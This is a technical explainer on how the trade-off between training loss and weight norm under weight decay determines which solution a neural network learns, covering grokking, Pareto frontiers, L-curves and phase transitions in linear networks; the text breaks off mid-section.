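# How the Trade-off Between Training Loss and Weight Norm Determines Which Solution a Neural Network Learns

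## Training loss, weight norm and the many solutions that fit

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights. During training, a computer starts with random weights, measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a fixed collection of examples (the training set), and adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the error. People want the trained network to give good answers on new inputs, which researchers call generalisation, but training only measures the error on the training set.

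A network of ordinary size has a great many weight settings that fit the whole training set, and those settings can give different outputs on almost every new input. Predicting what a network will do therefore requires knowing which of them training reaches. One account explains this using the training loss, which is the average error on the training examples, and the weight norm, which is the Euclidean length ‖θ‖ of the vector θ of all the weights. Weight decay, a common addition to training, pushes the norm down while the rest of training pushes the loss down. On this account, the trade-off between the two largely determines which solution the network learns.

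### Two losses and one penalty

The training loss L has two common forms. For a network that outputs a number, the usual choice is squared error: the squared difference between output and target, averaged over the training examples. A classifier outputs one score per class, a logit, and its answer is the class with the highest logit. Cross-entropy loss first converts the logits into probabilities. If z₁ is the logit of the correct class and z₂ to zₖ are the logits of the others, the correct class gets the probability

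p = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

and the loss on that example is −log p, again averaged over the training set.

Squared error can reach zero, but cross-entropy cannot, because the probability p of the correct class stays below 1 for any finite logits. With two classes and the correct logit 5 higher than the other, the loss is about 0.0067. Doubling both logits lowers it to about 0.000045 without changing the classifier's answer. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that a network with perfect accuracy can always lower its loss further, most easily by scaling up its logits. In typical networks this requires larger weights, as Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) note in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. An exact fit is a setting of the weights that gets every training example right. This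 means zero training loss under squared error, but under cross-entropy the loss can keep falling long after the fit is exact.

The gradient ∇L(θ) records how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases. Gradient descent steps against it, over and over:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. Most practitioners estimate the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step, which makes the method stochastic gradient descent.

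Weight decay changes the objective from L to L + (λ/2)‖θ‖², where λ sets the strength. The gradient of the added term is λθ, so the step becomes

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L(θ).

Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss and also shrinks every weight by the same small fraction. Under plain gradient descent, this shrinkage is equivalent to adding the weight-norm penalty to the loss. The two differ under AdamW, which many experiments on this subject use, because AdamW rescales the loss gradient but not the shrinkage.

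Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, set out to explain why weight decay helps on new data, an observation for which they cite a 1987 paper by Geoffrey Hinton. They trained a network of about 8,400 weights on NetTalk, a task of pronouncing English words, and tested it on 1,000 words outside the training set. A small weight decay clearly lowered the squared error on those words and, to a lesser extent, the share of wrong phonemes. Their explanation has two parts, and the more important one for the choice of solution concerns training sets that leave some of the weights undetermined.

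### More weights than constraints

Suppose a network has two weights and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is the input (1, 1) with target 2. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit this example exactly. The weight pairs (1, 1), (2, 0) and (10, −8) all fit, with squared norms of 2, 4 and 164. On the new input (1, −1), they produce outputs of 0, 2 and 18.

Without weight decay, the starting point determines which of these solutions gradient descent reaches. The loss depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂, so each step adds the same amount to both weights, and their difference never changes. A run from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and a run from (3, −3) ends at (4, −2). Weight decay shrinks the difference at every step, and the loss gradient does not counteract this, so both runs end near (1, 1). Each weight falls slightly short of 1 because the penalty also reduces the sum. At λ = 0.4, both weights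 settle at about 0.91, with a training loss of 0.033 and a squared norm of 1.65.

Krogh and Hertz proved the general version for linear networks. In directions of weight space orthogonal to all the training inputs, the loss gradient is zero, so the weights keep their starting values unless weight decay shrinks them exponentially toward zero. An infinitesimally small λ therefore selects the smallest-norm solution among all the exact fits, and they report that this solution is the best on average in the linear case. They also explain that when the training targets contain errors, a larger λ helps because it keeps the network from fitting the errors completely, and that the best λ grows in proportion to the variance of the errors.

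The argument is less rigorous for non-linear networks. With p training examples, one output and W weights, an exact fit must satisfy p equations in W unknowns. If any solution exists and p is smaller than W, the solutions form a surface of dimension at least W − p. That surface is generally curved, and there may be others disconnected from it. With a small weight decay, training settles at the lowest-norm point of whichever surface it has reached. Krogh and Hertz concede that nobody can prove this is the best choice in general.

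A network can fit its training data exactly and still do no better than chance on new data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained a small version of the Inception image classifier, with about 1.65 million weights, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. With the true labels and no weight decay or other explicit regularisation, the network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images and 85.75 per cent on the test images. When they replaced the training labels with random ones and trained again with the same settings, training accuracy was still 100 per cent, but test accuracy was 9.78 per cent, about chance for ten classes. Training took only a small constant factor longer.

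A network that can fit any labelling of all 60,000 images can fit the training set exactly in more than one way. It can fit the correct labels on every image, or the correct labels on the training images and wrong labels on every test image. The second fit would have perfect training accuracy and zero test accuracy. The random-label result does not show this directly, because random labels make a different training set. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n examples of d numbers each, which comes to about 122,000 weights for 60,000 images at the resolution they used. The Inception network has more than ten times as many weights, though the count is only a rough guide because its architecture is different.

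Fitting the training set therefore does not determine which solution a network learns. Something else in the procedure does, and weight norm is an obvious candidate because training so often includes a penalty on it. The evidence from the same paper is mixed. In its favour, Zhang and colleagues note that in linear models, a solution forced to fit random labels on the test data has a much larger norm than the smallest-norm exact fit. But weight decay raised the Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75 to 86.03 per cent, and the network could still fit random labels with weight decay on, though AlexNet, another image classifier, could not. In a linear method on handwritten digits, better preprocessing of the images halved the test error while the norm of the smallest solution rose from about 220 to 390. Those two solutions should not be ranked by norm, however, because they take different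 inputs, and the norm needed for a given output depends on the inputs.

The reasoning from small norm to good generalisation also has a gap. Krogh and Hertz called the smallest-norm solution "the one that Ockham would probably have chosen". Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that this kind of appeal to simplicity still lacks a foundation. Classical learning theory has theorems that connect the simplicity of a whole class of models to good generalisation. Accounts of modern networks instead define simplicity as a property of an individual model, such as low norm, and no theorem connects that property to performance on new data. Which solution weight decay selects is therefore a separate question from whether that solution generalises.

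### Modular addition and grokking

Researchers on this subject mostly use addition modulo 113, a task whose rule is known. Nobody can write down the rule that separates cats from dogs in photographs, so it is hard to say what an image classifier has learned. In modular addition, the network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and 112 and has to output the remainder of a + b after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Each number is a separate symbol to the network, with no indication that 5 comes after 4. The network can either store the training answers one by one (a memorising solution) or find a rule that also covers the questions left out of training (a generalising solution).

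Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found that a network can fit its training data long before it generalizes. In their most dramatic example, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half barely improved until 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near a million. They named this late jump grokking.

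Nanda and colleagues studied a run on addition modulo 113 in detail. They trained a small one-layer transformer (the architecture behind current language models) on 30 per cent of the pairs, about 3,800, and tested it on all the rest. They used AdamW with λ = 1 for 40,000 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training set. The run went as follows:

- **Up to epoch 1,400.** Training loss falls quickly and training accuracy reaches 100 per cent. Test loss stays high.
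- **Epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** Both loss curves are nearly flat. The sum of the squared weights, which is the squared norm, falls steadily.
- **Epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** Test loss drops suddenly and test accuracy rises to nearly 100 per cent. The squared norm drops sharply as well.

The network is already changing during the flat stretch in the middle. Nanda and colleagues found that the final network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles, at five different frequencies. They could then delete those frequencies from the outputs at any point in the run and measure the training loss again. Early on, the deletion made little difference. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it raised the loss more and more, so the network was already replacing memorised answers with the rule while its test accuracy was still poor. Test accuracy jumped when the remains of the memorising solution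 disappeared.

The network in this setting needed some form of regularisation to grok. It never grokked with λ = 0, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, could take the place of weight decay. Power and colleagues, however, ran their million-step example of grokking without weight decay. They also found that weight decay more than halved the data needed for generalisation compared with most other interventions. Weight decay therefore matters, but it cannot be the cause of every case of grokking.

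### A balance between two pulls

Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum explained the sequence informally in 2022, and Nanda and colleagues restate the explanation in an appendix that they label as speculation. While the network memorises, its weights grow and its loss falls. The pull towards lower loss weakens as the loss gets small, and the pull towards smaller weights strengthens as the weights get large. At some point the two balance and the training loss levels off. In symbols, the balance is

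∇L(θ) = −λθ

and Varma and colleagues make the same observation about any local minimum of the combined objective.

The plateau after memorisation is only an approximate balance. Making the memorised answers more confident would cost too much norm, and shrinking the weights would cost too much loss, but there remains a change that lowers both: a different mechanism that produces the same logits from smaller weights. Varma and colleagues call such a mechanism more efficient. If the rule for modular addition is more efficient than a store of 3,800 answers, then the combined objective favours a move from one to the other even though both get every training example right. The account comes down to three claims:

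1. Training with weight decay ends at a higher training loss than the network could reach, in exchange for a smaller norm. The two-weight example does this exactly, and the balance equation implies it for any network that settles at a point with non-zero weights.
2. Each solution has a place on a plot of training loss against squared norm, and the lowest loss attainable at each norm traces out a frontier. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, used an early plot of this kind. Against weight norm, their training loss typically had the shape of an "L" and their test loss the shape of a "U", so that large-norm solutions could fit the training data and still fail on new inputs.
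3. Among exact fits, weight decay selects the solution that reaches a given training loss with the smallest norm. The linear case has a proof. For the networks that grok, the evidence so far is a falling norm alongside a change of mechanism, which is what the claim predicts but could also have another cause.

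## Drawing the frontier and finding the point weight decay selects

Take all the weight settings of a network that share the same squared norm r = ‖θ‖², and keep only the one with the lowest training loss. Repeating this for every r gives a function

F(r) = min { L(θ) : ‖θ‖² = r }

and its graph is the frontier. On a plot with squared norm on the horizontal axis and training loss on the vertical axis, every weight setting lies either on this curve or above it.

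In multi-objective optimisation, the falling part of such a curve is called a Pareto front. A point is on the front if no other weight setting lowers the loss or the weight norm without raising the other. In *Efficient and Sparse Neural Networks by Pruning Weights*, Reiners, Klamroth and Stiglmayr (2020) apply this idea to regularised training, treating the loss and the size of the weights as two objectives of equal standing and λ as the trade-off between them.

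For the earlier network with two weights and the loss L = (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², the frontier has a formula. At squared norm r, the largest possible sum of the weights is √(2r), which occurs when the weights are equal. For r below 2, this sum is less than the target of 2, so the lowest loss is (2 − √(2r))². From r = 2 onwards, some pair of weights sums to exactly 2, so the lowest loss is zero. The curve starts at a loss of 4 and falls steeply at first, then more gently until it reaches zero at r = 2.

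The frontier of a neural network can flatten out as the norm grows, but it should not rise. Liu and colleagues explain in a footnote that surplus norm can go into weights that have no effect on the output. Rescaling can also change the norm without affecting the output if the network uses ReLU neurons, which output zero for a negative input and the input itself otherwise. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number β and its outgoing weights by 1/β changes the network's norm but leaves its outputs exactly the same. A measured curve that rises at large norms is therefore a sign of failed optimisation.

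### The slope at the optimum

The penalty is the same for all weight settings with the same r, so the best of them is the one on the frontier. Minimising the penalised objective over all the weights thus reduces to minimising F(r) + (λ/2)r over a single number. Where the curve is smooth, the minimum lies where

F′(r) = −λ/2.

Raising the squared norm by one unit adds λ/2 to the penalty. The increase is worthwhile as long as it lowers the training loss by more than λ/2, which holds until the frontier's slope reaches −λ/2.

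The condition also works in reverse. At a penalised optimum ∇L(θ) = −λθ, and taking the dot product of both sides with θ gives

λ = −θ·∇L(θ) / ‖θ‖².

For a network on a smooth part of the frontier, this formula yields the weight decay that would balance it there.

In the two-weight example with λ = 0.2, the slope condition gives r = 1.81, with both weights at 0.952. The optimum has a lower total than either of two exact fits:

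| Weights | Training loss | Squared norm | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.952, 0.952) | 0.009 | 1.81 | 0.181 | 0.190 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 4 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

Under squared error, an exact fit is not optimal for any λ above zero unless the all-zero network already fits. Shrinking every weight of an exact fit by a small fraction ε lowers the penalty by about λε‖θ‖². The loss rises only in proportion to ε², because its gradient is zero at an exact fit. For small enough ε, the penalty therefore falls by more than the loss rises. In the example, shrinking (1, 1) by 1 per cent adds 0.0004 to the loss and cuts the penalty by 0.0040, which is ten times as much. Shrinking it by 0.1 per cent adds 0.000004 to the loss and cuts the penalty by 0.0004, which is a hundred times as much.

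Cross-entropy loss stays above zero even when every answer is right, so the optimum can be an exact fit. Weight decay then limits how confident the network is in its correct answers.

### Solutions that no weight decay selects

Suppose a network has two candidate solutions. Solution A has a training loss of 0.05 and a squared norm of 10, and solution B has a loss of 0.001 and a squared norm of 60. The weight decay penalty is λ/2 times the squared norm, so B's penalty is 25λ higher than A's, while its loss is 0.049 lower. These differences cancel at λ = 0.00196. The penalised objective is lower for B when λ is below this value and lower for A when λ is above it.

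Now add a solution C with a loss of 0.04 and a squared norm of 30. C is a real compromise: it fits better than A and has a smaller norm than B. Yet it never has the lowest total:

| Solution | Loss | Squared norm | Total at λ = 0.0005 | Total at λ = 0.00196 | Total at λ = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.050 | 10 | 0.0525 | 0.0598 | 0.0650 |
| B | 0.001 | 60 | 0.0160 | 0.0598 | 0.0910 |
| C | 0.040 | 30 | 0.0475 | 0.0694 | 0.0850 |

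C beats A only when λ is below 0.001, and it beats B only when λ is above 0.0026. No value satisfies both conditions.

The reason is visible on the plot, where all points with the same penalised total lie on a straight line of slope −λ/2, and a lower line means a lower total. *Common Pitfalls to Avoid While Using Multiobjective Optimization in Machine Learning* (Akhter, Fährmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the minimisation as pushing this line down as far as it will go while it still touches the set of attainable points. The line always stops on the lower convex hull, which is the shape of a string pulled tight against the frontier from below. C lies above the straight part of the hull between A and B, so no line stops there. Reiners and colleagues state the general result that every optimum of the penalised objective is Pareto optimal, but varying λ is only guaranteed to reach all the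 Pareto optimal points if the problem is convex.

Training can still end off the hull, because gradient descent looks for a local minimum. Whether a frontier point can be one depends on how the curve bends there. Suppose the slope at r₀ equals −λ/2:

- **On a convex stretch**, F(r) + (λ/2)r has a local minimum at r₀. Every weight setting with a similar norm lies on or above the frontier, so the network is also at a local minimum of the full penalised objective. A run that starts nearby can stay there even if a better solution exists elsewhere.
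- **On a concave stretch**, r₀ is a local maximum along the curve. Moving along the frontier in either direction lowers the total, as long as neighbouring points on the frontier come from neighbouring weights. Training with weight decay does not settle at such a point.

A limit on the norm can select any point on the falling part of the frontier, including points above the hull, which a penalty cannot select. If training minimises the loss subject to ‖θ‖² ≤ 30, for example, B is excluded and C is the optimum. Every penalised optimum also solves a constrained problem, with its own squared norm as the limit, but when the frontier is not convex, some constrained solutions are not optimal under any penalty. Weight decay is therefore an unreliable way to set a network's norm. As λ falls through 0.00196, the squared norm of the optimum jumps from 10 to 60.

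### Sweeping the weight decay

The simplest way to draw the curve is to train the network many times with different values of λ and plot the final training loss, excluding the penalty term, against the squared weight norm. The experimenter has to choose which values of λ to use, how many random starts to run for each, and how long to train.

Geometrically spaced values of λ are a reasonable start, but Akhter and colleagues point out that nobody can tell in advance which values will spread the solutions evenly along the front. A more efficient rule is to take two known solutions, compute the λ at which their regularized losses are equal, and train there. If the hull lies below the straight line between them, a successful run finds a point on the hull below that line. Reiners and colleagues also choose λ adaptively from run to run, looking for "knee" solutions, where the front bends sharply.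 They penalized the sum of the absolute values of the weights and removed weights close to zero during training, which eliminated almost 99 per cent of the weights in one layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier.

Two runs with different values of λ can be checked against each other. Increasing λ from λ₁ to λ₂ raises the loss and lowers the squared norm. If both runs found the global optimum, the rise in loss divided by the fall in squared norm must lie between λ₁/2 and λ₂/2. A ratio outside this range means that at least one run stopped too early or ended in a local minimum. In the two-weight example, increasing λ from 0.2 to 1 raises the loss by 0.151 and lowers the squared norm by 0.534. The ratio is 0.283, which is between 0.1 and 0.5.

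The plot also reveals runs that missed the frontier, because each has both a higher loss and a larger norm than some other run. Runs with small λ are especially likely to miss it because they need long training. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir) shows that the slow reduction of the norm begins only after a time of order 1/λ. If λ is too large, every run can end at zero weights. A gap that remains however finely λ varies suggests that the frontier bulges upward there, in which case more values of λ will not fill it.

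### The L-curve and the choice of axes

Applied mathematicians have long drawn this kind of plot for inverse problems, where they recover an unknown x from measurements b ≈ Ax. Because small errors in b can cause large errors in the recovered x, they add a penalty on ‖x‖² to the squared misfit ‖Ax − b‖². Hansen and O'Leary (1993), in *The Use of the L-Curve in the Regularization of Discrete Ill-Posed Problems*, studied the plot of solution size against misfit size as the strength of the penalty varies. Hansen, in *The L-curve and its use in the numerical treatment of inverse problems*, traces early examples to Lawson and Hanson and to Miller.

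Hansen derives the same slope condition as above, that the squared misfit changes by −λ/2 for each unit of squared norm along the curve. He notes that for these linear problems the curve is always convex on linear axes. A sweep of λ therefore reaches every point on the curve, which is not guaranteed for neural networks.

The "L" appears when both axes are logarithmic. In one of Hansen's examples, with λ converted to the convention used here, λ = 8 gives a misfit of 6.86 and a solution norm of 4.28. At λ = 0.0008, the misfit is 0.0622 and the norm is 7.91. Lowering λ by a further factor of 44 barely improves the misfit, to 0.0606, and raises the norm to 8.20. Lowering a large λ improves the fit a great deal because the penalty was keeping the solution from fitting the real signal. Once λ is small, the solution already fits the signal, and the norm grows mostly because the solution is fitting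 measurement errors. A common rule is to choose the λ at the corner between these two regimes.

The corner is a less reliable guide to performance on new data. In *On the Treatment of Optimization Problems with L1 Penalty Terms*, Bieker, Gebken and Peitz (2020) fitted equations to noisy data from the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion. The equations at the corner of the front were significantly less accurate on unseen data than those at another point on it.

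Logarithmic axes also hide whether the front is convex, which determines the points weight decay can select. Akhter and colleagues warn that a front that is convex on linear axes can look non-convex on others. This can happen even when loss is plotted against the norm instead of its square. The curve L = exp(−r) is convex in the squared norm r, but as a function of the norm n = √r it becomes exp(−n²), which is concave for n below 0.71. The convex-hull argument for weight decay holds only on a linear plot of training loss against squared norm.

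### Following the curve step by step

Bieker, Gebken and Peitz use multiobjective continuation to avoid the gaps that a sweep leaves. The method starts from all-zero weights, which have the smallest possible norm, and repeats two steps. The predictor step moves the weights a short distance along the tangent to the curve of solutions. The corrector step then finds the nearest weights that satisfy the optimality condition exactly. This condition also holds on concave stretches of the frontier, so the method can pass through them.

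With the squared Euclidean norm, the condition is ∇L(θ) + λθ = 0. Differentiating it gives the direction of the predictor step,

dθ/dλ = −(∇²L(θ) + λI)⁻¹ θ

where ∇²L is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and I is the identity matrix. Lowering λ a little at a time is not enough, however. Since λ = −2F′(r), the value of λ falls along a convex stretch and rises again along a concave one. The calculation has to follow the curve itself and let λ go up or down as needed.

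Bieker and colleagues use the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, because penalizing it sets many weights to exactly zero. Their curve can have kinks where a weight becomes zero or nonzero, and much of their method is for finding the right direction after a kink. The convex-hull argument is the same with the L1 norm on the horizontal axis, but their curves are not frontiers in squared norm, so their numbers do not apply to weight decay.

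They tested the method on the Iris data, a small collection of flower measurements, using a network with 25 weights and two hidden layers of two neurons each. Large parts of the resulting front were non-convex. For comparison, they ran Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW builds, for 5,000 epochs from random starting weights with various penalty strengths. The Adam solutions formed two clusters, with none of intermediate sparsity. Runs with a strong penalty always went towards zero weights, while runs with a weak penalty or none came close to the front but had larger norms than the continuation solutions at a similar training error. At a penalty of 0.001 times the L1 norm, the starting weights determined which cluster a run ended in.

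By the convex-hull argument, a front with a large concave stretch would produce this pattern, and two local minima would explain the two outcomes at a single penalty strength. The sparser continuation solutions were also much more robust than Adam's on the held-out flowers. However, the network has only 25 weights, and the clusters alone cannot rule out that Adam has trouble reaching the solutions in between.

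The method requires a chosen step length and a new starting point for each disconnected piece of the curve. On the Iris data, Bieker and colleagues traced three pieces and then discarded every point that was worse than another in both training loss and weight norm. For large networks, the second-derivative matrix takes a great deal of computation. Swapping two hidden neurons leaves a network's outputs unchanged, and such symmetries can split the curve into several branches or make the matrix impossible to invert.

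Part of the front can be missing without anyone noticing unless the solutions are compared with those from another method. Bieker and colleagues also traced the front for a network of 173 weights that distinguished handwritten 3s from 6s in 6 × 6 pixel images. Adam found solutions with a slightly lower training error and a much larger norm, which suggested that the continuation had missed part of the front. The missing part made almost no difference to the test error.

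### Training at fixed norm

Liu and colleagues drew their L-shaped and U-shaped curves by holding the weight norm constant during each training run. They multiplied the usual random initial weights by a factor α, then trained on the loss alone, rescaling the weights after every optimiser step to the norm they had when training began. The final training loss is an estimate of the frontier at that norm and gives one point on the L-shaped curve. The test loss of the same weights gives one point on the U-shaped curve. They repeated this for many values of α to trace both curves.

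In principle, this method reaches every part of the frontier, including concave stretches. But it relies on each run finding the lowest loss on its sphere of constant norm, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 conference version that this is generally not true for non-convex losses. The measured curve is therefore an upper bound on the frontier. They also plot the norm on a logarithmic axis, so the bends in their curves do not show which points weight decay could select.

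The experimenter has to choose the range of α, the learning rate and the number of steps. A single learning rate does not suit all norms equally well, because Adam's steps have roughly the same length whatever the size of the weights. At ten times the norm, each step turns the weight vector about a tenth as far. A training loss that rises at large norms is a sign that optimisation is failing. Liu and colleagues saw this rise for modular addition above α = 4, and for film reviews and molecules with large training sets, and they attribute it to optimisation problems.

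In the cleanest case, a network learns to imitate a second network that has the same shape and random weights. With 100 training examples, the training loss fell as α increased to about 1 and stayed near zero above that. The test loss was lowest near α = 1 and rose on both sides.

Liu and colleagues then used the curves to make a prediction about ordinary training, in which the norm is free to change. A network that starts with a large norm should first find a nearby solution that fits the training data but does not generalise. It should generalise only later, as its norm shrinks. They tested this by enlarging the starting weights and, on the real data sets, cutting down the training data:

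| Task | Training examples | α at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a random network | 100 | 2 | No generalisation without weight decay, late with λ = 0.03, sooner with λ = 1 |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 1,000 of 60,000 | Above 1 | Quick fit to the training set, much later rise in test accuracy |
| IMDb film reviews | 1,000 | 6 | Fit within 100 steps, test accuracy improving only from about step 1,000 |
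| QM9 molecules | 200 | 3 | Sharp drop in test loss near step 10,000 |

The delay did not appear with the standard starting norm. With large training sets, the training and test curves had similar shapes, so there was no range of norms in which a network could fit the training data but fail on the test data.

The molecule result supports a role for the starting norm but not for weight decay, because λ was zero in that run. Liu and colleagues infer that there was some implicit form of regularisation. This more modest reading fits a change in their abstract, where they called the mismatch between the two curves "the cause" of grokking in 2022 but called the dependence on weight norm "a cause" in 2023.

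Networks trained on modular addition showed the delay without enlarged weights. In ordinary training on addition modulo 113, the norm rose during overfitting and then fell below its starting value. When Liu and colleagues held the norm constant at α = 0.8, training and test accuracy improved together and the delay almost disappeared. This intervention is stronger evidence than the falling norm alone, but it also changed the starting weights and the path of training, so it does not isolate the effect of the final norm.

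They explain why arithmetic is special with a simpler addition task, in which they varied how the network represents the numbers, from in order along a line to randomly positioned. With large weights, the training loss was close to zero for almost any representation, while the test loss depended heavily on it. With smaller weights, the orderly representation had a lower training loss, because the rest of the network has to tell apart about p cases when the p numbers are in order, but about p² when their positions are random. The network can therefore reach a given training loss with a smaller weight norm if the representation is orderly, so shrinking the weights pushes it towards that representation. On MNIST, both losses depended only weakly on the representation, which would explain why digits show no such delay under standard settings.

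The paper drew several objections in a LessWrong thread, *Paper summary: Omnigrok, grokking beyond algorithmic data*. One commenter argued that a falling norm could not explain grokking, because grokking happens even at constant norm in the experiment with the random network. The commenter seems to have misread the plot. The value α = 2 sets the norm only at the start of those runs, and Liu and colleagues added a sentence to the conference version saying that the norm was unconstrained. The experiment is therefore not a counterexample, although it does not exclude grokking at constant norm in other settings.

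Another commenter made the more serious objection that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can give it almost any norm above some minimum without changing its outputs, so there cannot be one norm at which networks generalise. One of the paper's authors accepted the point in a reply. He wrote that the relationship between norm and generalisation is imperfect, and that the finding concerns the solutions optimisers actually reach from standard starting weights multiplied by α. He suggested that generalising solutions exist at many norms but are more common at some than at others. He added that the gap between training and test performance often appears only with a reduced training set, and that he did not yet understand why.

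This reply is a stronger objection to the test curve than to the frontier. A generalising network with inflated weights lies to the right of its smallest-norm version at the same training loss, and weight decay still favours the smallest-norm version. But a trained network's norm is not enough to tell whether it generalises. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Junior, Dumas and colleagues (2025) report many cases without weight decay in which the network generalised even though its norm grew during training.

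## What the network gives up as weight decay grows

Stronger weight decay raises the training loss by removing some parts of the fit while barely changing others. Depending on the network's depth, the lost parts can fade gradually or vanish at a particular λ. Linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, show both behaviours and are simple enough to solve by hand.

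### Two layers: weak patterns fade out first

A network with one input x, one hidden neuron and one output has two weights, a and b, and its output is abx. If the target is sx and the average of x² is 1, the training loss is (s − u)², where s is the true strength of the signal and u = ab is the strength the network has learned.

Many pairs of weights have the product u. The pair with the smallest norm is a = b = √u, which has a squared norm of 2u and therefore a penalty of λu. The objective becomes

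(s − u)² + λu

and its minimum is at

u = max(s − λ/2, 0).

Now give the network three unrelated inputs, each with its own output, and enough hidden neurons to handle them separately. The signal strengths are 3, 1 and 0.2. At λ = 1, the optimum is:

| Signal strength | Learned strength | Share kept | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 83% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0% | 0.04 |

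Every pattern the network keeps loses the same amount of strength, λ/2, so weaker patterns lose a larger share. A pattern of strength s disappears when λ reaches 2s, which is 0.4 for the weakest pattern, 2 for the middle one and 6 for the strongest.

A pattern with a large effect can also disappear early if it is rare. If an input's square is 1 in a fraction p of the examples and 0 in the rest, its loss is p(s − u)² and the pattern vanishes at λ = 2ps. A pattern of strength 3 that occurs in 2 per cent of the examples therefore vanishes at λ = 0.12, well before the common pattern of strength 0.2.

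Patterns vanish because the network has a second layer. In ordinary linear regression, with a single weight u per pattern, the penalty is (λ/2)u² and the optimum is u = s/(1 + λ/2). At λ = 1, all three patterns shrink to two thirds of their strength, and none reaches zero at any finite λ.

### Three layers: the output jumps to zero

With three weights in a row and a signal of strength 1, the smallest-norm way to produce a given output is again to make the weights equal. The objective is

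(1 − w³)² + (3λ/2)w².

Small weights now produce almost no output. Three weights of 0.1 multiply to 0.001, while two would multiply to 0.01. Increasing each weight from zero to a small value w lowers the loss by about 2w³ but raises the penalty in proportion to w², and the increase in the penalty is much larger when w is close enough to zero. The all-zero network is therefore a local minimum for every λ above zero.

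Any minimum other than the all-zero network must satisfy λ = 2w(1 − w³). Substituting this into the objective gives (1 − w³)(1 + 2w³), while the all-zero network has a total of 1. The two are equal when w³ = 0.5, which corresponds to λ = 0.794. As λ rises past this value, the best network's output drops from slightly above 0.5 to 0, and the training loss jumps from 0.25 to 1. A two-layer network at the same λ still has an output of 0.60.

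The frontiers for the two depths show where the difference comes from:

| Squared norm | Lowest loss, two layers | Lowest loss, three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two-layer frontier is (1 − r/2)² up to r = 2. It is steepest at the origin and convex throughout, so the optimum moves along it smoothly as λ changes. The three-layer frontier is (1 − (r/3)^(3/2))² up to r = 3. It is flat at the origin, concave until it reaches its steepest point at r = 1.19, and convex after that. A straight line from the all-zero network touches the curve at a squared norm of 1.89 and a loss of 0.25. The line's slope is −0.397, which equals −λ/2 when λ = 0.794. The curve lies above the line between its two endpoints, so by the convex-hull argument no λ makes an output between 0 and 0.5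 the best choice.

If λ rises slowly and each run starts from the previous run's weights, training can stay at the non-zero minimum past 0.794. That minimum disappears at λ = 0.945, where the output has fallen to 0.25. If λ is then lowered again, a network with weights near zero stays there under plain gradient descent. Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, give a formula for the point where the non-zero minimum disappears. For a pattern of strength s in a linear network with L layers, where L is at least 3, it becomes in the present convention

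λ = (2/(1 − k)) · (s(1 − k)/(2 − k))^(2 − k), with k = 2/L.

This point always lies above the λ at which the two solutions have equal totals.

With several patterns, each one has its own jump. In the three-layer network, the learned strength of a pattern of strength s jumps from s/2 to zero at λ = 0.794 × s^(4/3), and the training loss rises by 0.75 × s². For strengths of 0.2, 1 and 3, the jumps happen at λ = 0.093, 0.794 and 3.43, and the loss rises by 0.03, 0.75 and 6.75. The network loses the weakest pattern first, and the resulting rise in loss is easy to miss on a plot of the total training loss.

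### What has been proved for linear networks

Similar calculations work for matrices. A linear network multiplies its weight matrices into a single matrix, which decomposes into separate input-output patterns. The strengths of these patterns are the matrix's singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. *Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap* (2021) shows that penalising the weights of L layers is equivalent to adding

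(λL/2)(σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …)

to the loss. With two layers this is λ times the sum of the strengths, and with three it is the (3λ/2)w² of the example, because w² = σ^(2/3). *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) points out that this penalty is non-convex for more than two layers. As the number of layers grows, it comes to depend only on how many patterns are present, whatever their strengths. Deeper networks therefore have more reason to drop a pattern completely than to keep a weakened version of it.

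Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, proved how the collapse to zero depends on depth. They studied linear networks with a single output and allowed for noise in the hidden neurons, such as dropout. They borrowed the classification of phase transitions from physics and applied it to the lowest value of the penalised objective as λ varies. A transition is first-order if the slope of this value jumps, and second-order if the slope is continuous but its own rate of change jumps. The slope equals half the squared norm of the optimal network, so in a first-order transition the norm itself jumps. With their penalty strength converted to λ, the results are:

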